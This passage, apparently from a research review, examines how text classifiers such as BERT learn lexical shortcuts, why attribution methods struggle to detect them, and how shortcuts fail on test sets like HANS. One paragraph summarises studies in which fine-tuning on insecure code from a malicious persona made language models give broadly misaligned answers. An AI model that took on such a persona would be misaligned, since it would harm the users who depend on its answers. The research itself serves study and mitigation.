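Unlike Bastings and colleagues, a developer usually doesn't know which word to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined that situation using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to every training X-ray from a child before puberty. They counted a model as relying on a shortcut if adding the tag to other images switched more than 85% of its predictions to the associated class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

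They compared the attribution maps using a measure of visual similarity, on which 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for IG:

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's map of a tagged image, and the tag alone | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, and the tag alone | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| The two models' maps of an image without a tag | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

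IG highlighted the tag when the model relied on it. But for dogs it highlighted the tag almost as clearly when the model ignored it, so a user would have wrongly concluded that the model was using the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed a shortcut based on a blurred background, even when Adebayo and colleagues knew about it.

They conclude that the methods also fail when the user has no tagged images to inspect. The last row of the table supports this less directly than they suggest. A similarity below 0.4 is weak by their own standard, so the two models' maps did differ. But a user with only one model would have no second map for comparison, and could not infer a tag from an unusual map of an untagged image.

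Their experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, addresses this more directly. Participants saw explanations of a dog classifier's predictions and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend it for use. With attribution maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, the median rating of a model with a shortcut was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The median fell to 2 only for participants who had been warned and used a method that tests for concepts chosen in advance. The experiment did not include IG.

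*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well methods do this. A method can do well in such a comparison if its explanations contain traces of the shortcut, even if a person would not notice them.

Du and colleagues are better placed than the users in this experiment because their ranking by local mutual information (LMI) gives them a list of suspected shortcuts, though it covers only single words that are common and associated with a label. The false alarms are more worrying for them, because if IG behaves similarly on text, it could give a high score to a conspicuous word that the model ignores.

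### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies to every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature receives the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. IG, which was designed to satisfy completeness, has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

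The theorem concerns questions about how a model behaves near the actual input, such as whether its output would change if one feature changed slightly. Suppose a user must choose between two answers after seeing the attribution scores. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of choosing correctly when one answer or the other is true, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

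specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin does just as well, with 0.5 for each.

Models with a single feature x show why. If the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1, completeness fixes the feature's score at f(1) − f(0), the change in the output.

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | Score | Behaviour near x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, 2x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Constant |
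| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Rises with slope 1 |
| Absolute value of 2x − 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Rises with slope 2 |

Two of the three models get the same score, although only one of them responds to small changes. The third model is the most sensitive, and its score is zero. With more features, linearity causes the same problem in any model that adds up functions like these.

The theorem assumes, first, that the feature can vary within some range around its actual value and that the baseline lies outside that range. Bilodeau and colleagues state the result for continuous features but say it extends to discrete ones with more than a few values. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models, which IG describes correctly, don't.

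Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, anticipating the objection that training doesn't produce the least favourable model. For a simple family of polynomials with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the score is wrong in at least a quarter of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. IG and SHAP were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data but were no better on images. The experiments did not include text models.

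A stronger reply, at least for lexical shortcuts, is that the theorem concerns small changes to a word's embedding, whereas someone looking for a shortcut word wants to know what would happen if the word were absent. If the baseline represents absence, it lies inside the range of variation, and the theorem's assumption fails. In a model that adds up the effects of separate words, the IG score is then exactly the effect of removing the word. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise treats the choice of baseline as part of the attribution question.

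This defence is incomplete, because a zero vector does not represent a missing word to BERT. Words also interact, as with the two negations that each received half the credit although removing either one changed nothing. For the question of what would happen if another word replaced "not", the baseline is again irrelevant and the theorem seems to apply.

Some researchers instead give up one or both properties. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness as too restrictive, keeps linearity, and builds up attributions from simple functions whose explanation is obvious. The method in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) has neither property. It uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that either method fails, but this isn't evidence that their scores are faithful.

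Taking a norm does not by itself exempt Du and colleagues' method from the theorem, which covers any decision based on the scores, including one based on their norm. The theorem would not cover a decision based on a norm of the averaged gradient without the multiplication by the input.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if equally good models rank two correlated features in opposite orders, no single ranking can be faithful to all of those models. Words that often occur together, like those in "sleeping in", are plausible examples of such features, so a ranking from one training run may not hold for the next.

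Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and testing it by running the model on many changed inputs. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a small effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the output never changes faster than the input.

### Editing a pattern out of the text

Ravuru and Srivastava followed this approach for text in UNMASK, their test that edits suspected patterns out of real examples.

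For MNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava gave 5,000 training pairs without their labels to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. It generated 625 patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any pair, for example true if the hypothesis contains a negation. Removing duplicates and faulty programs left 172. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the patterns that were significantly associated with a label, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and required the association to hold in a separate part of the sample. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern. From the remaining patterns they chose ten, giving equal weight to the strength of the association, how common the pattern was and how well it predicted the label.

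GPT-4o also rewrote the examples to remove the pattern. A program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the correct label had not changed. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a classifier as using the pattern if the probability of the associated label fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall was significant at the 0.01 level. The table shows the average change, presumably for BERT, and the number of pairs in the test.

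| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change (points) | Pairs | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
| More than half the words of the shorter text shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | Both |
| Shared words more than 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
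| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one text | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Both |
| "All" or "every" in one text, "no" or "never" in the other, and similar pairs | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | BERT |
| "There", "is" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
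| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |

The odds ratio of 2.86, which Ravuru and Srivastava also quote for "never" alone, belongs to a list of 21 negations.

The last pattern's average change was larger than that of two patterns counted as used, and it failed the test mainly because only 27 pairs were available. By the paper's own estimate, the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the result is poor evidence that a model can ignore a strong correlation. RoBERTa's results are better evidence, because three patterns that changed BERT's predictions changed RoBERTa's by less than 3 points on the same rewritten pairs.

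Rewriting a pair can also change its correct label. A human reviewer judged that 45 of 50 rewritten MNLI pairs clearly kept their label and that the other five were borderline, as when "never" became "rarely". Suppose that one pair in ten became neutral, and that a model without shortcuts lowered the probability of the old label from 0.9 to 0.1 for those pairs. The average probability across all pairs would fall by 8 points, as much as for several of the contradiction patterns. RoBERTa's stability is evidence against this explanation for the three patterns that only BERT used, since a change of label should have affected both models. Changed labels remain a concern for the other patterns, especially those with smaller effects.

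Examples often contain several patterns, and in those cases GPT-4o removed them together. The measured change is therefore an upper limit on what each pattern contributes.

On sentiment, the test confirmed no patterns, and the average change was below 1 point. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the test does not flag legitimate cues, but their results for toxic comments suggest otherwise. The test confirmed all ten patterns there for both models. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, and removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 67 points. Yet insults are a legitimate cue for toxicity, just as "terrible" is for a bad review. The test can show that a model depends on certain wording, but people still have to decide whether the model should depend on it.

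### Edits compared with attribution

The main advantage of editing is that it measures a change in the prediction, so it doesn't depend on a baseline, a norm or a path through inputs the model has never seen. It also covers patterns other than single words, such as shared words or length, which are involved in the four largest effects in the MNLI table. A ranking of individual words would miss these patterns, so Du and colleagues could have been right about every word they examined and still have overlooked BERT's strongest shortcuts.

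The edits provide evidence about negation that attribution cannot provide. The pairs were rewritten to remain contradictions without the "not", yet BERT's confidence in the right answer fell by an average of 7.9 points. If the labels did stay the same, BERT relied on negation more than its meaning justified, although the fall is far too small to suggest total dependence.

Retraining gives some independent support for the results on overlap. HANS is a test set of sentence pairs with many shared words, in which overlap is a poor guide to entailment. When Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed patterns to retrain BERT, its accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0% with the best method, while its accuracy on MNLI hardly changed.

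Editing can only test patterns that a person or model has already proposed and that a short program can express, which mostly rules out topic and style. The results are also averages, so they don't show which words decided a particular prediction. IG scores every word in every example, including words nobody suspected, without any rewriting of the text. That makes it more useful for finding possible shortcuts than for confirming that a model uses them.

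A list of words based on statistics alone can also miss important possible shortcuts. When Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words by pointwise mutual information for toxic comments, the top ten were all insults. UNMASK's patterns, by contrast, included words for six of the eight religious, racial and other groups that human annotators had marked in the data. Removing such words changed BERT's predictions by more than 40 points.

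### Tracing a shortcut inside a model

Researchers can also change the network's internal values instead of the text. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) applies path patching to a sentiment classifier trained on reviews in which certain actors' names predicted the label. Path patching copies internal values from a run on one input into a run on another, but only along a chosen route through the network. If the output changes, the route carries information that affects the prediction.

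Most of the names' effect passed through a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. One head mattered much more than the rest, and it responded more strongly to the shortcut names than to random names.

To check this explanation, the researchers ran the test reviews with the name of an actor linked to negative reviews, then with a random name. In a third run, they kept the random name but copied in the internal values that the actor's name had produced along the route. This reproduced a large part of the shortcut's effect, even though the actor's name was not in the text.

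Such an experiment is stronger evidence of use than a high attribution score, because it changes the suspected mechanism and observes the result. It also takes more work, since patching needs a separate run for each component. The researchers here already knew which names to follow. Patching could show whether the encoder in Du and colleagues' model had moved a word's influence to another position before their attribution began.

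## Why shortcuts are learned early in training

Attribution, editing and patching all examine a model after training. Du and colleagues claim that, during training, models learn head words within the first few iterations because those words lower the loss fastest. A short calculation gives almost exactly this result for a very simple classifier, but BERT differs from that classifier in ways that weaken the argument.

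### The first step of gradient descent

Suppose a classifier ignores word order and has one weight, W(w, y), for each word w and label y. Its score for a label is the sum of that label's weights for all the words in the text, and a softmax turns the scores for the three labels into probabilities. Every weight starts at zero, so at first the classifier gives each label a probability of one third for any text.

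Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, −log q(correct label), where q(y) is the probability the classifier gives to label y. A text in which the word w occurs n times raises the weight W(w, y) by an amount proportional to n · (1 − q(y)) if y is the correct label, and otherwise lowers it by an amount proportional to n · q(y).

With q(y) equal to one third everywhere, these pushes add up to count(w, y) − count(w)/3 over the whole training set. This is the word's surplus under the label, compared with an even split. If each label has a third of all word occurrences, so that p(y) = 1/3, dividing by the total number of occurrences gives

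change in W(w, y) ∝ p(w) · ( p(y | w) − p(y) )

This is a special case of a formula for linear softmax classifiers that Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) derive in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*.

The result is close to local mutual information (LMI), the score behind the ranking. When p(y | w) is only slightly above p(y), the logarithm in LMI is roughly the relative difference between them, so LMI is roughly equal to the same product. For stronger positive associations LMI is larger, but with three labels it is never more than 1.65 times the product. The two differ more for negative associations. If a word never occurs under a label, its LMI for that label is zero, but gradient descent still lowers its weight for that label.

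For the four words in the invented dataset and the label "contradiction", the sizes are:

| Word | p(w) | p(y given w) − p(y) | First step | LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.0200 | 0.267 | 0.0053 | 0.0071 |
| never | 0.0020 | 0.567 | 0.0011 | 0.0018 |
| the | 0.0600 | 0.007 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| vacant | 0.0002 | 0.667 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

The order is the same in both columns. The weight for "not" moves 40 times as far as the weight for "vacant", although "vacant" occurs only in contradictions. For a small step, the amount by which a weight lowers the loss is proportional to the square of its change, so "not" lowers the loss about 1,600 times as much as "vacant" does. Du and colleagues are therefore right, for this classifier, that the head lowers the loss fastest.

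The first training step doesn't determine the final weights. In SNLI, a classifier with a weight for each phrase would at first move the weight for "in the" more than twice as far towards contradiction as the weight for "nobody is", because "in the" has a larger surplus in contradictions. But "in the" is a weak cue that a small weight can fit, so its weight soon stops growing. The weight for "nobody is" keeps rising because the phrase occurs only in contradictions.

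### What Adam changes

Word frequency continues to matter after the first step of plain gradient descent. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analyses a linear model that predicts the next word from the current one, with squared error as the loss. Each step multiplies the error in a word's weights by 1 − ηπ, where π is the word's frequency in the input and η is the learning rate.

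The most common word limits the learning rate η, because training becomes unstable when η is far above the inverse of that word's frequency. When η equals that inverse, the most common word's error disappears in one step. If word frequencies follow Zipf's law, the error for the 1,000th most common word takes about 690 steps to halve.

Du and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Researchers often study a simplified version called sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. In the invented dataset, the first step of sign descent would move the contradiction weights of all four words equally far, whatever their LMI.

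The effect on later training is also large. In Kunstner and Bach's model, the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size, while for sign descent it grows only with the square root of vocabulary size.

Kunstner and colleagues observed a similar contrast when they trained GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text. They grouped the words the model had to predict by frequency. With stochastic gradient descent, the loss hardly fell on the rarest words, while with Adam it fell in every group.

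Kunstner and colleagues reproduced the effect with images of handwritten digits. They added about 10,000 classes with five images each to the ten original classes, which had about 5,000 images each, so that half of the data belonged to rare classes. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam made progress on both. They also proved, for a simplified problem, that the loss on a class with frequency π falls in proportion to 1/(πt) after t steps of gradient descent, whereas with sign descent it falls exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on π.

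These experiments vary how often each answer occurs. But in MNLI the three answers are about equally common, and the rare items are words in the input. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that rare input words could cause the same difficulty, and the calculation by Kunstner and Bach supports this for a linear model.

Adam therefore weakens the link between LMI and the order of learning, but probably doesn't remove it entirely. Training uses small batches, and a word can affect the gradient only if it is in the batch. "Vacant" occurs twice, so it could appear in at most two batches per pass through the data, while "not" would appear in far more.

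### What pre-training changes

BERT's classifier applies the same weights to every vector from the encoder, so an update that changes its response to one word also changes its response to words with similar vectors.

Suppose a linear classifier takes these vectors directly as input, and that the vectors for "not" and "never" have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8. Considering only these two words, the first step raises the contradiction score of "not" by 0.0053 + 0.8 × 0.0011, or 0.0062, and that of "never" by 0.0011 + 0.8 × 0.0053, or 0.0054. The score of "never" rises 87% as much as that of "not", compared with 21% if each word had its own weight.

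A model could therefore learn a rare negation early, even if the word is in the tail, because it has already learned from common negations how to treat similar vectors. In that case, the LMI of individual words would be a poor predictor of the order in which the model learns them. The total LMI of a group of similar words would be a better predictor, but Du and colleagues rank each word separately.

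Pre-training also gives a model expectations about text. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that a spurious feature draws large gradients precisely because the pre-trained model doesn't expect it. Their features are personas and political leanings. In one of their cases, all the training examples contain insecure code that seems to come from a malicious programmer. They divide the loss into two parts:

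loss ≈ −log p(T) − log p(S | T)

T is the task of writing the code, and S is the malicious persona. A pre-trained model can already write code, so the task part of the loss produces moderate gradients. But the model assigns malice a low probability in a coding task, so the persona part of the loss is large at first and produces larger gradients.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume this in their method, and the evidence for it is indirect. They cite an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which models trained on insecure code did not become broadly misaligned if the data presented the code as teaching material. That result shows that framing matters, but the experiment didn't measure gradients.

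In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a coding model with 32 billion parameters, found the direction that accounted for most of the change in its weights, and then repeated the fine-tuning while blocking changes in that direction. The second model gave no misaligned answers to unrelated questions and kept 98% of the first model's performance on the task. We would expect this if the persona dominated the original update.

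The argument doesn't easily apply to the classifiers of Du and colleagues. Their output layers start with random weights, so their initial predictions are uninformative about the labels, and every association between a word and a label is about equally surprising. The argument is more relevant to a language model that can already do natural language inference (NLI). Such a model should make only small errors on correctly labelled pairs, with or without a "not", which leaves little gradient for learning a shortcut.

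### Comparing the model after one epoch and after six

To measure early learning, Du and colleagues saved each model after the first epoch, or pass through the training data, and compared it with the final model after six. For every training example, they calculated the integrated gradients (IG) scores of the words in both versions. They then defined

vᵢ = the cosine similarity of the two lists of scores if both versions predict the same label, and vᵢ = 0 otherwise.

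The similarity, v, is 1 if the scores in one list are a constant multiple of those in the other. Du and colleagues reason that a model learns shortcut examples early, so the scores for those examples should hardly change afterwards. They add v to u, which indicates whether either of the two highest-scoring words is in the head. They then rescale the sum to between 0 and 1 to get the shortcut degree, b.

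A high v shows only that an example's scores were stable. If a model learned an easy example after one epoch without relying on a shortcut, and its scores then stayed the same, v would also be high. v also cannot provide evidence that models learn shortcuts early, because the definition already equates shortcuts with early learning.

High values of v are also hard to avoid. The scores are norms, so they are never negative, and even two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. If the scores of three words change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, a different word has the highest score, but v is still 0.82.

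The encoder began to change only after the first epoch, which also complicates the comparison because the scores in the two lists are for different vectors. A word's score can change because the encoder has moved information to another position, even if the model still relies on the same words.

### Training on one half of the data first

Du and colleagues tested the order of learning more directly by dividing the MNLI training set into equal halves, the "shortcut samples" with high values of b and the "hard samples" with low values. They trained BERT-base for one epoch on one half and then the other, in both orders, and measured its performance on validation data ten times.

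When the model trained on the shortcut half first, validation loss fell and accuracy rose over the first five measurements. Both trends reversed during the hard half. Du and colleagues conclude that b measures the shortcut degree faithfully, and that models also learn the shortcut examples first when the data are in random order.

Part of this result could come from how the examples were split. Since v records which examples the model had learned by the end of the first epoch, a split that depended on v would automatically put quickly learned examples in the shortcut half.

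v hardly affects the split. It always lies between 0 and 1, while u is either 0 or 1, so no example with u = 0 can have a higher b than an example with u = 1. In MNLI, u is 1 for 51.3% of the examples. The shortcut half therefore contains only examples with u = 1, and v only determines which of the examples with u = 1, equal to 1.3% of the dataset, go into the other half.

This avoids most of the circularity, but the experiment then tests little more than u, which may reflect how many common words a text contains. Each label has its own head, so the two halves may also differ in their mix of labels, which Du and colleagues don't report. If one label were much more common in the hard half, a model trained on that half would learn to predict it too often, and validation accuracy would fall even if shortcuts played no part.

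The experiment also provides limited evidence about BERT. It covers only the first epoch, when the encoder was frozen, so it concerns how quickly a new classifier learns from fixed vectors. The first measurement came after about 39,000 examples, too late to show what happened in the first few iterations.

A better test would identify the shortcut examples without using the trained model. It would then mix all the examples and track the model's progress on each group.

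### Paired questions in reading comprehension

Lai, Zhang and colleagues ran nearly this test in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021). They took questions from SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer is a phrase from a passage, and made two versions of each. One question asks when Luther graduated. In the challenging version, the passage says that he entered university in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506, so a model has to connect "graduate" with "received his master's degree". The shortcut version omits the sentence with 1501, which lets a model answer by picking the only date.

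They first trained BERT on each version separately. It reached an F1 score of 90% on the training questions after 250 steps with the shortcut version and 350 with the challenging one. F1 measures how much the predicted phrase overlaps with the correct one. They also hid some of the 768 numbers in BERT's final vectors from the part that picks the answer. To reach 91%, BERT needed 96 of these numbers for the shortcut version and 384 for the challenging one.

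They then mixed the two versions. Scores on shortcut questions rose much faster at first than scores on challenging ones, even when shortcut questions made up only 10% of the training data. With BiDAF, a model older than BERT, the score gap in that setting peaked at 27 points and later narrowed to 24. When 90% of the training questions had shortcuts, BiDAF soon reached about 85% on shortcut questions but made little progress on challenging ones over the next 800 steps.

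These results support the claim that models learn shortcuts early, but faster progress on the shortcut version doesn't prove that the model used the shortcut. A passage with a single date is easier for any method, including one that understands the question.

Lai and colleagues also found that BiDAF scored 69% on challenging questions when trained only on challenging questions, but 55% when 90% of its training questions had shortcuts. They suggest that once a model has solved most of its training questions with a shortcut, the few that remain do little to make it learn anything harder. But the size of the training set was fixed, so the number of challenging questions fell from 6,306 to about 630. Training on those 630 alone would show how much of the drop came from having fewer challenging questions to learn from.

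### Simple features and common features

Du and colleagues link early learning to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest features that predict the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines simplicity precisely for artificial data. A feature's complexity is the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify examples as accurately as that feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie above a threshold and all negative ones below it, and four if positive and negative examples alternate in five bands.

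They trained networks on data with one simple feature and many complex, five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. When they shuffled the values of the simple feature among the test examples, the networks did no better than chance. Shuffling all the complex features made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. When the simple feature was absent, the networks learned the complex ones with perfect accuracy.

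The bias persisted even when the simple feature was less reliable than the complex ones. In another dataset, the simple feature alone allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature alone allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95%.

By this definition, "not" and "vacant" are equally simple, because a single threshold separates texts that contain a given word from texts that don't. Simplicity bias could therefore explain why a model learns from single words before it learns how two sentences relate, but not why it would learn common words before rare ones. That order has to come from word frequency or from similarities between words. Du and colleagues describe the preference for single words and the preference for common words as one preference.

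It is also unclear how far the finding extends to natural language. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier studies demonstrated extreme simplicity bias on partly artificial data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Also, every example in Shah and colleagues' data contains every feature, whereas most texts contain neither "not" nor "vacant".

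### Gradient starvation

Learning one word early can slow the learning of others. In the simple classifier, a text raises the weights of its words for the correct label in proportion to 1 − q(correct label), which is 0.67 at the start of training. If the weight of "not" has grown enough to give the correct label a probability of 0.95, this factor is only 0.05, so the text raises the weights of its other words by about a thirteenth as much as it did at the start.

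*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for this effect and linked it to frequency. In its simplified model, every example of a class contains one feature, and a share λ of the examples also contains another. Neither feature occurs outside the class, so each is perfect evidence for it. Training stops when the network assigns every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a new input with only the rarer feature, the network's confidence is then at most

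1 / (1 + e^(−λ · log((1 − δ)/δ)))

| Share of examples with the rarer feature | Limit if training stops at 99% | Limit if training stops at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 51% | 52% |

A feature that occurs in 1% of the examples therefore leaves the network close to guessing, even though it never misleads.

The paper also tested the effect on photographs of cats and dogs, after brightening all the dogs and darkening all the cats. A network trained on these images perfectly classified new images with the same alteration. On unaltered photographs its accuracy was 43.2%, worse than guessing.

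The table applies only to features that never occur without the common one. A rare word in a contradiction with no negation would still receive its full gradient update. Gradient starvation can therefore explain why models learn rare words poorly only to the extent that those words appear in the same texts as common words that are already enough to predict the label.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the argument from the speed of learning to the trained network. One feature starves another if strengthening the first makes the trained network respond less to the second. The paper proves that this happens with the usual cross-entropy loss when two features of unequal strength overlap in the same examples. The proof assumes a task with two labels and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters.

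In one of its experiments, a network can separate two classes of points only with a curved boundary. Shifting the points slightly makes a straight boundary possible, with a very small gap between the classes. The network then uses only the horizontal position of each point. Longer training, dropout and a switch to Adam didn't change this.

The result for Adam matters for the argument about BERT. Adam reduces the advantage of common words by making the updates more equal in size, but starvation depends on how much error is left to correct, and no optimiser can recover a signal that has disappeared from the gradient. Starvation isn't always harmful, because ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature is as reliable in the test data as in the training data.

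### A proof for a shortcut and a harder rule

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a network learns a shortcut first, and their proof does not assume that the network behaves linearly. Each input is a list of d values, each either +1 or −1. The label is positive if the first two values differ and negative if they are the same, a rule known as XOR. Neither of these values predicts the label by itself. The third value is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a share λ of the examples. The remaining values are noise.

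An artificial NLI task could have the same structure. Suppose two sentences contradict each other whenever exactly one of them is negated, and some irrelevant word usually appears in contradictions. A model can use the irrelevant word to solve most examples, but it needs both sentences to solve them all.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and stochastic gradient descent trains both layers together on fresh data at every step. Training goes through three phases:

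- In a very short opening phase, the shortcut weight of each hidden unit takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, so that the two reinforce each other.
- The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR rule also grow, but with a much smaller head start, because neither of the two values correlates with the label alone. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction depends almost entirely on the shortcut.
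- For the rest of training, the network is increasingly confident on examples where the shortcut works. This slows the growth of the shortcut weights and suppresses the XOR weights, much as in gradient starvation.

At the end, accuracy is close to 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and close to zero on those where it fails. By then, the network has seen roughly as much data as it would need to learn the XOR rule if there were no shortcut.

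The theorem requires an extreme correlation. As d grows, λ must shrink faster than 1/log d, so exceptions to the shortcut eventually disappear from the data. The theorem also sets conditions on the learning rate, network width, initial weights and batch size. But only the last phase requires the extreme correlation. The analysis of the first two phases also covers a constant λ, so even a weaker shortcut is ahead early in training.

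Word cues in language datasets are much closer to this weaker case. In the FEVER training set, for example, 17% of the occurrences of "did not" are in claims that aren't refuted. The comparison is loose, because the shortcut in the theorem has a value in every example, while most claims don't contain "did not". The theorem's shortcut also plays no part in the rule, whereas "not" can be both a shortcut and part of the meaning.

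LaBonte and Muthukumar studied constant correlations mainly through simulations with 100 input values and ten hidden units. When λ was large enough, the shortcut weights grew and then shrank, and several units learned the XOR rule around step 500. The network eventually used separate groups of units for the rule and the shortcut, and it never fully forgot the shortcut. In further simulations with 50 units and a large λ, the network ended up classifying every example correctly, including those where the shortcut failed.

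They explain this recovery with a calculation for a single idealised unit. Once the shortcut weight has levelled off, the remaining errors come increasingly from the exceptions, and these errors drive the XOR weight upward at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ)

The XOR weight catches up after time log(√γ / s)/R, where s is its initial size and γ is log((1 − λ)/λ). Dividing this time by the learning rate gives the number of steps. With a learning rate of 0.05 and an initial size of 0.01, this is about 250 steps if the shortcut fails in 10% of the examples, 1,200 if it fails in 1%, and 8,100 if it fails in 0.1%.

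## What shortcuts cost outside the training distribution

Du and colleagues also claim that accuracy falls when words that predicted the label in training no longer do so. They trained models on FEVER and MNLI in the usual way and tested them on four datasets that other researchers had built to make particular shortcuts fail.

### How the test sets break a shortcut

Schuster and colleagues built the Symmetric set for FEVER. They took a claim and its evidence, then wrote a second claim and piece of evidence that contradict the first ones but are related to each other in the same way. Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs.

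| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers (original) | He played for the Lakers for 13 seasons (original) | Refuted |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | He played for the Giants and no other team | Refuted |
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | He played for the Giants and no other team | Supported |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | He played for the Lakers for 13 seasons | Supported |

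Every claim appears once with each label, so no phrase in a claim, including "did not", helps predict the label. The full set has 956 pairs, four for each of 239 originals. Two people relabelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended labels in 94% of cases.

Gururangan and colleagues used their hypothesis-only classifier to divide the MNLI test pairs into an easy set, which it labelled correctly, and a hard set, which it labelled incorrectly. A model that relied on exactly the same cues as this classifier would score zero on the hard set, known as MNLI-hard.

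HANS tests whether models rely on word overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, generated its 30,000 pairs from templates so that every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. In half of the pairs, the premise entails the hypothesis. For example, "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer". In the other half it doesn't, as with the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors". Contradiction and neutral both count as "not entailed", so a model that predicts entailment from word overlap scores 50%, the same as guessing.

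McCoy and colleagues had a reason to expect this from models trained on MNLI. Among the training pairs with full overlap, they found 2,158 labeled as entailment and only 261 labeled otherwise. In 133 of those 261 exceptions, only the premise contains a negation. A model could handle those with a separate negation rule and keep its overlap rule.

### The accuracy of ordinary models

These are the results of Du and colleagues for models without any correction for shortcuts, averaged over three training runs.

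| Test data | BERT-base | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER development set | 85.10% | 85.57% |
| Symmetric, version 1 | 54.01% | 54.95% |
| Symmetric, version 2 | 62.40% | 62.35% |
| MNLI development set | 84.20% | 82.37% |
| MNLI-hard | 75.38% | 72.95% |
| HANS | 52.17% | 53.83% |

BERT-base lost 31 and 23 points on the two Symmetric sets, 9 on MNLI-hard and 32 on HANS. Schuster and colleagues had already found similar drops for FEVER, with BERT falling from 86.2% to 58.3% and two older systems from just over 80% to between 55% and 59%.

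The evidence that a lexical shortcut caused the drop is strongest for the Symmetric sets and weakest for HANS.

### The Symmetric sets

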